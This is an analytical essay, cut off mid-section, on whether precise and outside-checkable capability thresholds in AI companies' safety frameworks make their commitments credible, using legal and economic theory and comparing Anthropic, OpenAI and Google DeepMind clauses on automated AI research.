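# Outside verifiability as an argument for precise AI safety rules

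## Safety frameworks, rules and standards

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models. Most frameworks cover three dangers: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI that automates AI research at the level of human experts. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In each, the company says what it will do if one of its models becomes dangerous, ideally before it has such a model.

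A company can promise loosely to keep risk "acceptable", or it can name a measurable threshold and a consequence for crossing it. One common argument for the precise version is that people outside the company can tell whether it kept its promise, which makes the promise more credible. This argument depends on several separate claims about companies, the people watching them and the wording of promises, and some of those claims are much more certain than others.

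### If-then commitments

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable ("frontier") AI models, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and the first pilot followed that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). At the core of most frameworks is a promise that if a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold, the company will put further safeguards in place, or halt if it cannot.

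Under OpenAI's framework, as it stood at the end of 2025, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if, for example, it would enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A model at that level needs safeguards even during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Under Meta's framework, the company will stop development if a model reaches the critical risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk.

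*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, describes a fuller version of the same structure. The company first sets an explicit risk tolerance, stating how much harm it will accept and at what probability. It then pairs a measurable indicator of risk with one of how well its safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches a given level, the safeguard indicator must reach a corresponding level, and if it can't, the company pauses. This is an ideal, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published frameworks are a good deal looser. Of the twelve that METR compared in December 2025, nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development.

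Safety frameworks spread beyond a handful of companies largely because of the AI Seoul Summit. On 21 May 2024, at the summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Signatories without a framework promised to publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, calls for companies to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. "In the extreme", signatories commit not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep risks below those thresholds.

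In the UK government's announcement of the companies' AI safety commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. The commitments' closing definitions, however, state that "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached" without specifying who should be able to do so. Companies also commit to explaining how, "if at all", external actors take part in assessing adherence. A company could satisfy both clauses with a threshold that only its own staff can check.

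Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. By the end of 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. IBM and Samsung had published related documents, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed the other six signatories, including Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai), as having published nothing yet. In its July 2026 scorecard, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute still listed no framework for Mistral or Z.ai and urged both, along with Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, to publish a full one.

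The documents also change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. These documents are no longer purely voluntary. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and New York and Illinois have followed. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust but Verify* that California can still choose how detailed those frameworks should be.

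### Speed limits and satisfied executives

Legal theorists describe that choice as one between rules and standards. A rule's content is set before the conduct takes place, so applying it takes little judgement. A standard's content is settled only when someone judges the conduct. "Do not exceed 50 kilometres an hour" is a rule, and "drive at a speed reasonable for the conditions" is a standard. The speed limit is also a bright line, meaning a rule with a sharp boundary, often a number. Not every rule is a bright line. "Slow to walking pace beside a school" tells drivers in advance what to do, but people could argue about what counts as "walking pace" or "beside".

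In November 2026, Anthropic decided to hold back its latest frontier model for six weeks while researchers strengthened its safeguards against unauthorised hacking. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The six-week delay is a bright line, so anyone can check whether Anthropic waited. But the condition for extending it is a standard. If the model comes out in January, outsiders will know that Anthropic declared itself satisfied, but they will have no fixed measure against which to dispute it.

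Framework clauses tend to mix rules and standards. Anthropic's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as quoted in the March 2025 edition of METR's survey, concerns a model that can "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training. That phrase is a standard, but the clause also specifies a comparison between what attackers could achieve with the model and what they could achieve with online resources from 2023, given funding, up to a year and no specialised expertise at the outset. These details leave less room for argument, though someone still has to decide what "significantly" means. In the same edition, METR notes that there is no consensus on how to determine an "acceptable level" of risk, so a promise to stay within one leaves nearly everything to later judgement.

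METR found that xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the other companies. Microsoft deliberately uses qualitative thresholds, arguing that they offer flexibility while the understanding of frontier risk is still developing.

### Kaplow's cost analysis

*Rules Versus Standards*, by the legal scholar Kaplow (1992), is the best-known economic treatment of the choice between the two, though it is not about AI. It compares the costs of each and when they fall. A rule usually costs more to create, because its drafters have to work out in advance what the right conduct is. A standard usually costs more to use, because people have to guess what it will require of them, and whoever judges them afterwards has to work out what the right conduct was.

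It follows that rules pay where the same situation comes up often. Suppose that writing a rule takes W more hours than writing a standard, and that each use of the rule saves a hours of interpretation. Over n uses the rule is cheaper if

n × a > W.

As a hypothetical example, a rule that takes 90 extra hours to draft and saves three hours each time it is applied breaks even after 30 uses. A speed limit reaches 30 uses quickly, but a norm for a once-in-a-decade event may never do so.

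Kaplow adds that when people can easily find out what a rule requires, their conduct is more likely to reflect its content than it would reflect the content of a standard that has yet to be defined. He also separates the question of when a law is given its content from the question of how detailed it is. Rules can be simple or detailed, and simplicity causes some of the over- and under-coverage that people blame on rules themselves.

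AI thresholds do not clearly pass this test. They take a lot of work to write, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, acknowledges in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that setting and evaluating thresholds for biological risk can be challenging. Each company releases only a few frontier models a year, and a company that revises its policy several times in a year may have to repeat some of the drafting work each time. But thresholds may also be used between releases. Staff may consult them at every round of testing, and regulators may compare a dozen companies against similar ones. It is therefore uncertain whether thresholds are used often enough to justify the work of drafting them, and the answer probably differs from clause to clause.

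Kaplow's argument is about cost, not trust, so it would apply equally to a company that everybody believed. He counts the effort of whoever judges the conduct afterwards, but easier checking is only one of several savings he considers. People who defend precise AI thresholds on grounds of verifiability argue instead that the wording changes how far a company's promise binds it.

### The argument from outside checking

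That claim depends on five premises. "Outsiders" here means anyone who checks a commitment without controlling the company's decisions, including journalists, raters, regulators, and also employees, who can see evidence that the others can't.

1. A promise restrains a company only if breaking it costs the company something.
2. That cost comes from outsiders, who must learn of the breach and agree that it is one.
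3. Precise wording makes agreement likelier on the evidence that outsiders have.
4. The restraint gained outweighs what precision loses.
5. No better means gives the same assurance.

If all five hold, developers should write their safety promises as precise thresholds, and should do so mainly because others can then check them.

Premise 1 is too strong as a claim about people, who sometimes keep promises against their own interest when nobody is looking. It is more plausible for companies in a race. Stelling and colleagues list competitive pressure to put speed ahead of safety among the distinctive difficulties of managing AI risk. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases making them depend on what competitors do. This is evidence that such pledges are hard to keep, but weaker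 evidence that companies will break them, since a company that openly amends a promise hasn't broken it. Precision may still help when a company amends a promise. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit risk tolerance gives observers a reference point for seeing when a company lowers its standards.

Premise 2 requires outsiders to find out what happened and then agree on what to call it. Precise wording mainly helps with the second condition. On the first, ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy brief, says that the California law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The premise also omits consequences that don't require an outside observer, such as a board dismissing an executive or staff resigning.

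The qualification in premise 3 about "the evidence that outsiders have" matters because outsiders may lack the evidence to check even a precise rule. A speed limit is of little use to a police officer without a radar gun. Similarly, a company might promise to halt if a model scores above 80 per cent on some test, then run the test privately and publish nothing. The threshold is precise, but no journalist can tell whether the model crossed it. Economists who study contracts make a related distinction between what a party can observe and what it can prove to a court. Stelling and colleagues find that vague commitments make it difficult to determine whether companies have kept them, which supports the half of the premise that says vagueness hinders checking but doesn't show that precision is enough to make checking possible.

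Someone could accept all of this and still prefer standards, because the first three premises establish only that precision produces some restraint. Premise 4 concerns the drawbacks of precision, and Microsoft in effect denies it, at least for now, by defending qualitative thresholds. When the science is young, a number fixed today may turn out to measure the wrong thing. The drawbacks may also differ from clause to clause. Little is lost by setting an exact deadline for publishing a test report, but a lot might be lost by defining "dangerous" exactly.

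Premise 5 compares precise wording with the alternatives. Ziosi and colleagues describe an approach that lets companies design their own risk management and empowers government bodies to verify the companies' claims. An inspector who can read the unpublished test results may be able to apply a standard well, much as a court decides whether a driver was careless. If enough such inspectors existed and the public trusted them, precise wording would be less necessary.

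### Other reasons for drawing a bright line

Outside checking is one of at least five reasons to want precise thresholds, and it may not be the main one.

Precise rules also guide staff. An engineer with a test result needs to know whether to call someone, and can judge that more reliably from a number than from the word "severe". This is close to Kaplow's point about conduct. If a model starts doing something alarming during training, a fixed trigger lets the company act faster because it doesn't have to debate whether the situation is bad enough. Customers, investors, governments and rival developers can plan better if they know in advance what will make a company stop. Finally, setting a threshold early can protect decisions from self-interest. The executives who decide whether a model is safe enough also stand to gain from releasing it, and under pressure they may talk themselves into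 the convenient answer.

Two hypothetical cases help separate outside verifiability from the other benefits of precise rules. If a company writes an exact threshold and shows it only to its own staff, the threshold guides them and speeds up decisions just as well as a public one would. It also keeps much of its protection against temptation, since colleagues would notice if the leadership crossed it. But outsiders can't use it to predict what the company will do, and nobody without inside access can check whether the company complies. If the company instead publishes the threshold but never the test results, outsiders who believe the company can plan around the threshold, but they still can't check compliance. Anyone who would want the exact threshold just as much in both cases wants it for some reason other than outside verifiability.

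A company's reasons for writing precise safety rules affect how it should draft them. Thresholds meant to guide staff should be tied to whatever the company's internal tests measure best, however obscure, but thresholds meant to satisfy outsiders should be tied to things outsiders can see, such as release dates, published reports and the results of tests that someone else can run.

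## Precise, observable and verifiable

A promise can be precise even if outsiders can't check whether it is kept, though people who argue for precise rules on the grounds of outside checking tend to treat the two as the same. A clause is precise if its wording leaves little room to argue about what would breach it. A fact is observable to a particular outsider if that outsider can learn it. A breach is verifiable if someone can show third parties enough evidence for them to agree that it happened. Unlike precision, which depends only on the wording, observability and verifiability depend on who has what evidence.

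### A pianist's contract

Economists distinguish observable facts from verifiable ones to explain why real contracts leave so much out. Suppose a café owner hires a pianist for Friday evenings. The pianist agrees to play from eight until ten, to play with energy, and to practise at home for ten hours a week.

The playing hours are verifiable. If the pianist leaves at nine, the customers can confirm it to a judge. The energy is observable to the owner but hard to verify. Both parties know when a performance was listless, but a judge who wasn't there has only one person's word against another's. The owner can't even observe the practice, although "ten hours a week" is as precise as any term in the contract.

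Two papers made this kind of problem central to contract theory. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, argue that when a contract cannot cover everything, it matters who owns the assets, because the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. Hart and Moore (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, study a buyer and a seller who both learn what a good is worth and what it costs to make, although a court cannot. The court can see whether the trade happened and what the buyer paid, but if the trade falls through, it can't tell which of them refused.

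An AI company that publishes a safety framework is in the owner's position. It controls the models and test records, so it decides whatever the wording leaves open. It can also amend the framework without the agreement of the public it wants to reassure. The third party is more often a newspaper's readers, a customer or a legislator, and seldom a judge. These groups may accept weaker proof than a court would, but they can't order the company to hand over documents.

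A fact can be observable to many people and still be hard to verify. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at least 200 employees see the unredacted version of each Risk Report, the company's regular assessment of the dangers its models pose. If one of them concludes that a model has crossed a threshold and the leadership disagrees, that employee may be unable to convince anyone outside the company without disclosing confidential material, even if they know the relevant facts as well as the chief executive does.

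### Exact promises that nobody can check

Suppose a company promises to keep the chance that its models cause more than a thousand deaths below 1 in 10,000 a year. The promise is precise, but outsiders have no way to measure the probability. If the true chance were 1 in 100, a hundred times the limit, a decade would still pass without a disaster about 90 per cent of the time:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90.

If the company kept exactly to its limit, the figure would be 99.9 per cent. Ten years without a disaster are therefore very weak evidence that the company kept its promise. A disaster would be much stronger evidence that the company broke it, but by then the promise would have failed at its purpose.

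Some current documents have exact numbers in a similarly unhelpful place. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers, among other things, the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Anyone could count the deaths afterwards, but before release OpenAI relies on "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI describes its tiers for loss of control entirely in words and has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation.

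Stelling and colleagues want measurable indicators alongside a risk tolerance. An outsider might be able to check these indicators, though they are proxies and can measure the wrong thing. The researchers also object to thresholds defined by words such as "severe" without measurable conditions, which can be quantitative or qualitative.

Outsiders can also check a promise whose content is largely a matter of judgement. Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and whether the benefits justify the risks. The company intends these reports to be "direct, candid, and informative". Readers may disagree about whether a report is candid, but anyone can see if six months pass without one. This check is limited, because a poor report published on time satisfies the duty to publish. Still, a published report gives critics specific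 claims to dispute, and Anthropic must disclose where it has made redactions.

An exact deadline helps outsiders only if they know when the period began. Anthropic also promises to publish an extra analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed in public. Anthropic makes that determination privately, so outsiders don't know when the 30 days end.

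### Five parts of a checkable clause

Consider a hypothetical promise: "If any model that we sell or use internally can break into a bank's network without human help, as judged by a named laboratory's published test, we will switch it off within seven days." To show that the company broke it, an outsider would have to establish five things:

- **The trigger**, which is the fact that sets the clause off. Here it is the model's ability to break into the network.
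- **The test**, which is how anyone finds out whether the trigger has occurred. Here it is the laboratory's test.
- **The scope**, meaning the models and uses that the clause covers. This one covers models sold to customers and models used inside the company.
- **The response**, which is what the company must then do. Here it must switch the model off.
- **The deadline**, which is seven days.

The trigger and the test need separate attention because a company can describe a danger clearly without an agreed way to detect it. xAI ties one of its thresholds to how often a model gives dishonest answers on a published benchmark, so an outsider could run much the same test on a released model.

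A clause is only as checkable as its weakest part. Suppose an outsider has a 90 per cent chance of establishing each of four parts, and a 20 per cent chance of establishing the fifth. The chance of establishing all five can't be higher than 20 per cent, and if the parts are independent it is lower still:

0.9⁴ × 0.2 ≈ 0.13.

Tightening a part of a rule that is already strong achieves very little. If the test is secret, cutting the deadline from seven days to five doesn't help a journalist check compliance. The duty to publish Risk Reports is easy to check because the calendar is both its trigger and its test.

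Companies often leave their response to a crossed threshold vague as well. Stelling and colleagues found that most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions, including pausing development. Even if an outsider proved that a model had crossed a threshold, they would have no breach to report, because the company had promised only to consider acting.

### The number that Google DeepMind removed

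Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI each have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The worry is that models could help build their successors so quickly that companies couldn't prepare for new dangers in time. The three thresholds are similar enough to compare, but they differ a lot in precision.

Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis. In version 2.0, a model reached the research acceleration threshold if its use resulted in AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)". Version 3.0 dropped the figure and changed the wording to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, keeps that wording.

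This definition lost its only number in version 3.0. Google DeepMind (2025) described its threshold definitions in that release as "sharpened" to identify the threats that most need strict governance. That description may be fair for the changes as a whole, but it doesn't fit this one.

The loss is easy to overstate, because the "e.g." in the earlier wording made 2x only an illustration. Google DeepMind could have argued about whether an acceleration of 1.7 times counted, though it would have had a much harder time explaining why 3 times didn't. Under the current wording, people can disagree about both how much acceleration is substantial and which years are "historical". Neither wording specifies how to measure AI progress.

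The test is a bigger obstacle for most outsiders. To judge whether it is near the threshold, Google DeepMind may use information about its own progress in accelerating research, in addition to evaluations of its models. This is sensible because Google DeepMind doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does itself, whereas an attacker seeking biological weapons might work harder than the company's testers to draw out a model's abilities. The company's own records may well be the best evidence available, but a journalist can't see them.

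Removing "2x" therefore made little difference to what the public could check. It mattered more to an employee or inspector with access to the progress data, who could previously have pointed to a doubling but now has to argue about what "substantially" means.

The response is also loosely defined. For models that reach this threshold, Google DeepMind recommends "Security level 3", based on a scale by the research organisation RAND for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. But the company can also proceed if it "otherwise" assesses its security as adequate, for example because others protect similar models to the same degree. It also follows the goals and principles of RAND's levels, not the concrete measures that RAND lists as benchmarks. Even an outsider who could inspect the security systems would struggle to show that they fell short.

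Google DeepMind also does not promise to announce that a model has reached the threshold. If it judges that such a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, it "aims" to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities. According to the newsletter analysis, version 3.1 is an improvement overall, but the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

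### Twice the pace and five times the pace

Anthropic, by contrast, defined its number carefully. Its threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research.

Anthropic explains that doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years of progress into one. If AI developers' computing power and the efficiency of their methods each triple in a normal year, that year's gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate would make it 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold, because the gains multiply. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would have expected and the fastest it has observed over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.

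These details prevent several misunderstandings, but they also give an outsider more to prove. Someone who wanted to show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold would need to know the current pace, the fastest earlier pace, the pace that Anthropic would have expected without AI's help, and what caused the difference. The expected pace is a counterfactual, so no record of it exists. Anthropic also names no single measure of the "aggregate capabilities" whose growth it is tracking.

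Anthropic's own staff have had trouble with the clause. The company revised it in April 2026 and again in July, when it decided that a steady or slowing overall pace could not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. It also acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Outsiders can at least learn what Anthropic has concluded, because it promises to discuss in its Risk Reports whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds. They can also see some of its response. Once a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic must send any significantly redacted Risk Report to at least one external reviewer, and will ask the reviewer to publish its findings. Anthropic firmly commits to delaying development, the more serious consequence, only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has clear evidence that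 no rival will soon have a comparable model. Outsiders would struggle to check what evidence it has.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classifies a model as "Critical" for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example is achieving the improvement from o1 to o3 in four weeks. Once a model reaches this level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

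The test is again the weak part. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI does not define a "generational" improvement, a way to compare releases, or the length of "several months". The post also argues that progress itself is hard to measure. One estimate of how fast training methods are improving, by the research group Epoch AI, has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months, a roughly threefold range. A fivefold acceleration might still be detectable, since it is larger than that range. The post's better point is that much recent progress comes from later stages of training, which researchers measure even less precisely.

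OpenAI also applies the test itself. Its internal Safety Advisory Group makes a "holistic judgment" from all available evidence, and the company's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations. According to the LessWrong post, OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.5 lists outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement. The post proposes that OpenAI instead halt when a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled human two months. An independent body would measure this using METR's existing method. This change would greatly improve the test, provided the evaluators could examine models before release.

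A company's own disclosure can spare outsiders from having to detect a trigger themselves. This happened with OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which calls for the same halt. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold.

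Outsiders still had trouble judging OpenAI's response. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks for its latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold, while some work on Astra continued under stricter security. Whether that met the promise to halt depends on when OpenAI had specified safeguards good enough for the Critical level. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to publishing information about safeguards for major deployments, but not while a model is still in development. In the August post, OpenAI also said it would revise the framework.

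The table compares the three research clauses part by part.

| Part | Google DeepMind (April 2026) | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Substantially" faster progress, with no number | Twice the earlier pace, or models able to replace all research staff | Five times the 2024 pace for "several months", or a superhuman research agent |
| Test | Internal progress data and evaluations | Anthropic's own determination, with no single named measure | "Holistic judgment", with no named measure |
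| Scope | Safeguards on use cover external release and high-risk internal use | Released models, plus internal ones that Anthropic judges significantly riskier | Planned frontier releases and major internal agents; OpenAI settles unclear cases |
| Response | Level 3 security, or security the company judges adequate | Safety measures and external review; delay only in some competitive situations | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards |
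| Deadline | Before the deployment concerned, with no date | Risk Report within six months; no dates in the policy for most other measures | None stated, but "halt" implies at once |

### Who could check these clauses

A journalist would need the company's help to check the trigger of any of the three clauses. Without that help, a journalist can still check whether Anthropic's reports and external reviews appear, and whether a company that has announced a crossing releases the model anyway. An outside evaluator can check somewhat more by testing released models. But all three clauses depend at least partly on how fast research is moving inside the company, which a test of a finished model doesn't measure directly.

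Organisations that rate frameworks can check the wording. They can see that Google DeepMind removed a number, even if they don't know how fast its research is going. Stelling and colleagues warn that without a change log and reasons for each change, observers can't easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a weaker commitment. Comparing versions shows how a company's promise has changed, but not whether the company kept it.

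A regulator with the power to demand internal records could verify much more, and the differences between the clauses would start to matter. Under Google DeepMind's clause, the regulator would still have to decide how much acceleration is substantial. Under Anthropic's, it would have a number but would have to settle what pace to expect without AI's help. Under OpenAI's, it would have to choose a measure of a "generational" improvement. If progress were running at ten times the 2024 pace, several reasonable measures might all put it at more than five times that pace, and the vagueness of the definition would matter less.

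Employees may be able to see the same evidence earlier. OpenAI lets staff request a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive information. An exact threshold would help them recognise a breach and convince a regulator who can obtain the records. It would help less with newspaper readers, who would have to take the employee's word for the measurements.

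Exact numbers are therefore most useful to people who already have inside access, which weakens the case for precision as a way to reassure everyone else. A duty to publish the underlying progress data on fixed dates would probably do more to help the public check these clauses than changing "substantially" back to "2x".

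## How outside checking makes a promise credible

An AI company usually makes its safety promises well before it has to keep them. Promising to halt at a dangerous level of capability is easy while no model is close to it, but keeping the promise becomes much harder once the company has paid to train such a model and a rival is about to release a similar one. Anyone who can foresee that situation has reason to doubt the promise from the start, even if the company makes it sincerely, a difficulty economists call the commitment problem.

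In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling used the example of a kidnapper to show how a promise can become credible. The kidnapper would like to free the victim but fears that the victim will then talk to the police. The victim is willing to promise silence, but both of them know that a free victim has no reason to keep quiet. Schelling's solution is for the victim to confess to a shameful act, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, who could reveal it later. This gives the victim a reason to stay silent, which makes the promise believable. Schelling made a similar point about companies, which benefit from the "right" to be sued because few people would lend money to a company that nobody could sue.

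The same idea underlies Premise 1 of the argument for precise AI rules, which is that a promise restrains a company only if the company loses something by breaking it.

### Houses on a flood plain

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes the commitment problem in ordinary government policy. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain, and the government announces that it won't pay for dams and levees there. If people believed this, they wouldn't build. But they can see that once the houses exist, the government will find it worthwhile to protect them. So they build, and the government pays for the dams and levees. Each decision the government makes is the best one available at the time, but the result is worse than if a law had banned building from the outset.

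Their main example concerns inflation. They assume that unemployment in a given year is

u = u* + λ(xᵉ − x),

where u* is the "natural" rate of unemployment, xᵉ is the inflation that people expected, x is actual inflation and λ is a positive constant. Unemployment falls below its natural rate only if inflation turns out higher than people expected, so a government that has promised stable prices has a reason to spring a surprise. People who understand this expect the higher inflation. Expected and actual inflation are then equal, the bracket is zero, and the country has more inflation with no fewer people out of work.

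The background paper to Kydland and Prescott's 2004 Nobel Prize treats this "time consistency" problem as their key insight. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that it is easy to see why citizens complain about a greedy despot, but Kydland and Prescott found a problem even in a society of identical households. Kydland and Prescott write that policymakers should not be denied discretion because they are "stupid or evil", but for other reasons. Premise 1 likewise assumes only that AI executives will choose what looks best when the time comes, not that they are dishonest.

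The parallel with AI companies is incomplete. A government suffers when people disbelieve its promise about the flood plain, because they build houses there. An AI company suffers from disbelief only if someone would have acted differently had they believed its promise. For example, legislators might have held back a stricter law, a researcher might have agreed to join, or a rival might have slowed down because it no longer feared losing its lead. Otherwise, the company has little reason to make its promise believable, although the public still has reason to want that.

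Kydland and Prescott end with advice close to the argument for precise AI rules. They suggest that in a democracy, rules should probably be simple and easily understood, so that it is obvious when a policymaker departs from them. They also suggest making rules slow to change except in emergencies, for example by having Congress pass monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. The advice about simplicity sounds sensible, but they didn't derive it from their equations, which don't include anyone who could miss a breach or dispute whether one had happened.

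### How much a promise can deter

Suppose a company would gain G by breaking a promise, for instance by releasing a model it had promised to hold back. A public finding of breach would cause it a loss L, through lost customers, departing staff, stricter regulation or fines. Outsiders find a breach with probability d if the company breaks the promise, and wrongly find one with probability f if it keeps the promise.

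Breaking the promise is worth G − dL to the company on average, and keeping it is worth −fL. Keeping it therefore pays when

G < (d − f)L.

False findings matter as much as true ones. If critics will accuse a company of breaking a promise whether or not it does, d and f are equal, and even an enormous penalty gives the company no reason to keep the promise.

Under premise 2, outsiders must both learn the facts and agree that they amount to a breach. If o is the chance that the facts become visible, and r is the chance that the audience agrees once they are, then

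d = o × r.

Precise wording mostly affects r and f, while publishing test results mostly affects o. The table applies the formula to three kinds of clause, with L set at 100 and illustrative probabilities.

| Clause | o | r | d | f | Deters gains up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, with visible facts | 0.9 | 1/3 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 10 |
| Precise, with published results | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 76 |
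| Precise, with unpublished results | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 4 |

When outsiders can see the facts, the vague clause deters breaches that would bring a gain of up to 10, while the precise clause deters those worth up to 76. Of the 66-point increase, 51 points come from outsiders agreeing more often about real breaches and 15 from fewer false findings. If results are unpublished, however, the precise clause deters less than the vague clause does when the facts are visible. Even with no false findings, it would deter only breaches worth up to 9, because nine in ten breaches stay hidden.

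On the same figures, deterring a gain of 50 would take a penalty for a finding of breach of about 66 under the precise clause with published results, 500 under the vague clause, and 1,250 under the precise clause with unpublished results. Few outsiders could impose a penalty large enough, by itself, to make a hard-to-check promise credible.

These results depend on the inputs. The vague clause might deter more than the table shows, because people might agree quite often that a flagrant breach of it is a breach. Precision might also help less. If it raised r only to 0.5 and cut f only to 0.15, the clause with published results would deter gains up to 30, which is still three times the figure for the vague clause but much less than 76. The finding that o and r multiply is more robust, and it means that d can't exceed the chance that outsiders learn what happened, however exact the wording.

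That chance has to refer specifically to breaches. A company might publish nine test results out of ten and withhold the one that shows a model over the threshold. Most of its results would be visible, but o would be close to zero. A duty to publish every result by a fixed date would help, because outsiders could treat a missing result as a breach in itself.

The calculation also leaves out restraints from within the company. If these are strong, the company may keep a promise that it would break under the formula. A company in a race may also face a gain from breaking its promise so large that no realistic penalty outweighs it. At a gain of 200, none of the three clauses would restrain the company, however well worded.

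### Changing the promise instead of breaking it

A company that wants to escape a promise can often reinterpret or amend it more easily than break it. In *Parchment and Politics*, Levinson (2011) asks why powerful people obey constitutional limits that have become inconvenient, when they could ignore or rewrite them. Levinson traces doubts about whether such limits can bind the powerful back to Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in 1651 that "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound". An AI company that writes, interprets and amends its own framework is in much the same position.

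Suppose that openly amending the precise clause would cost the company 15 in criticism. Amending would also remove the risk of a false finding, which costs 5 on average (0.05 × 100), so the net cost would be 10. The company therefore does better by amending whenever it stands to gain more than 10. A clause that seemed to deter gains up to 76 now deters gains only up to 10, without anyone finding a breach.

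Kydland and Prescott's two-year delay addresses this weakness. If an AI company had to wait six months between announcing a weaker threshold and relying on it, it could lose much of the gain from beating a rival to market. A long delay would also keep bad thresholds in force, which is presumably why Kydland and Prescott allow for emergencies. But if the company decides what counts as an emergency, it can avoid the delay.

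Precise wording makes a weakened threshold easier to notice and so makes amendment more embarrassing, though not necessarily embarrassing enough.

### Exchange rates and money growth

Economists long suspected that a government's promises are more credible when the public can see whether it keeps them. Atkeson, Chari and Kehoe set out to prove this in *On the Optimal Choice of a Monetary Policy Instrument* (2007). They quote Persson and Tabellini, who noted in 1994 that the public can easily monitor a promise about the exchange rate, but knew of no convincing argument that this made such a promise a better way to gain credibility.

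In the part of their analysis that bears most on promises, a central bank chooses between two ways of controlling inflation. It can set the exchange rate, or it can aim for a certain growth in the money supply. The two differ in what Atkeson and colleagues call tightness and transparency. A tight instrument is closely linked to inflation, which is what the bank ultimately cares about. A transparent instrument lets the public see what the bank did. People can look up the exchange rate, but they can't observe the money growth that the bank intended. They see only inflation, which also depends on random shocks:

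inflation = intended money growth + shock.

If inflation comes out high, the bank may have cheated or may have been unlucky.

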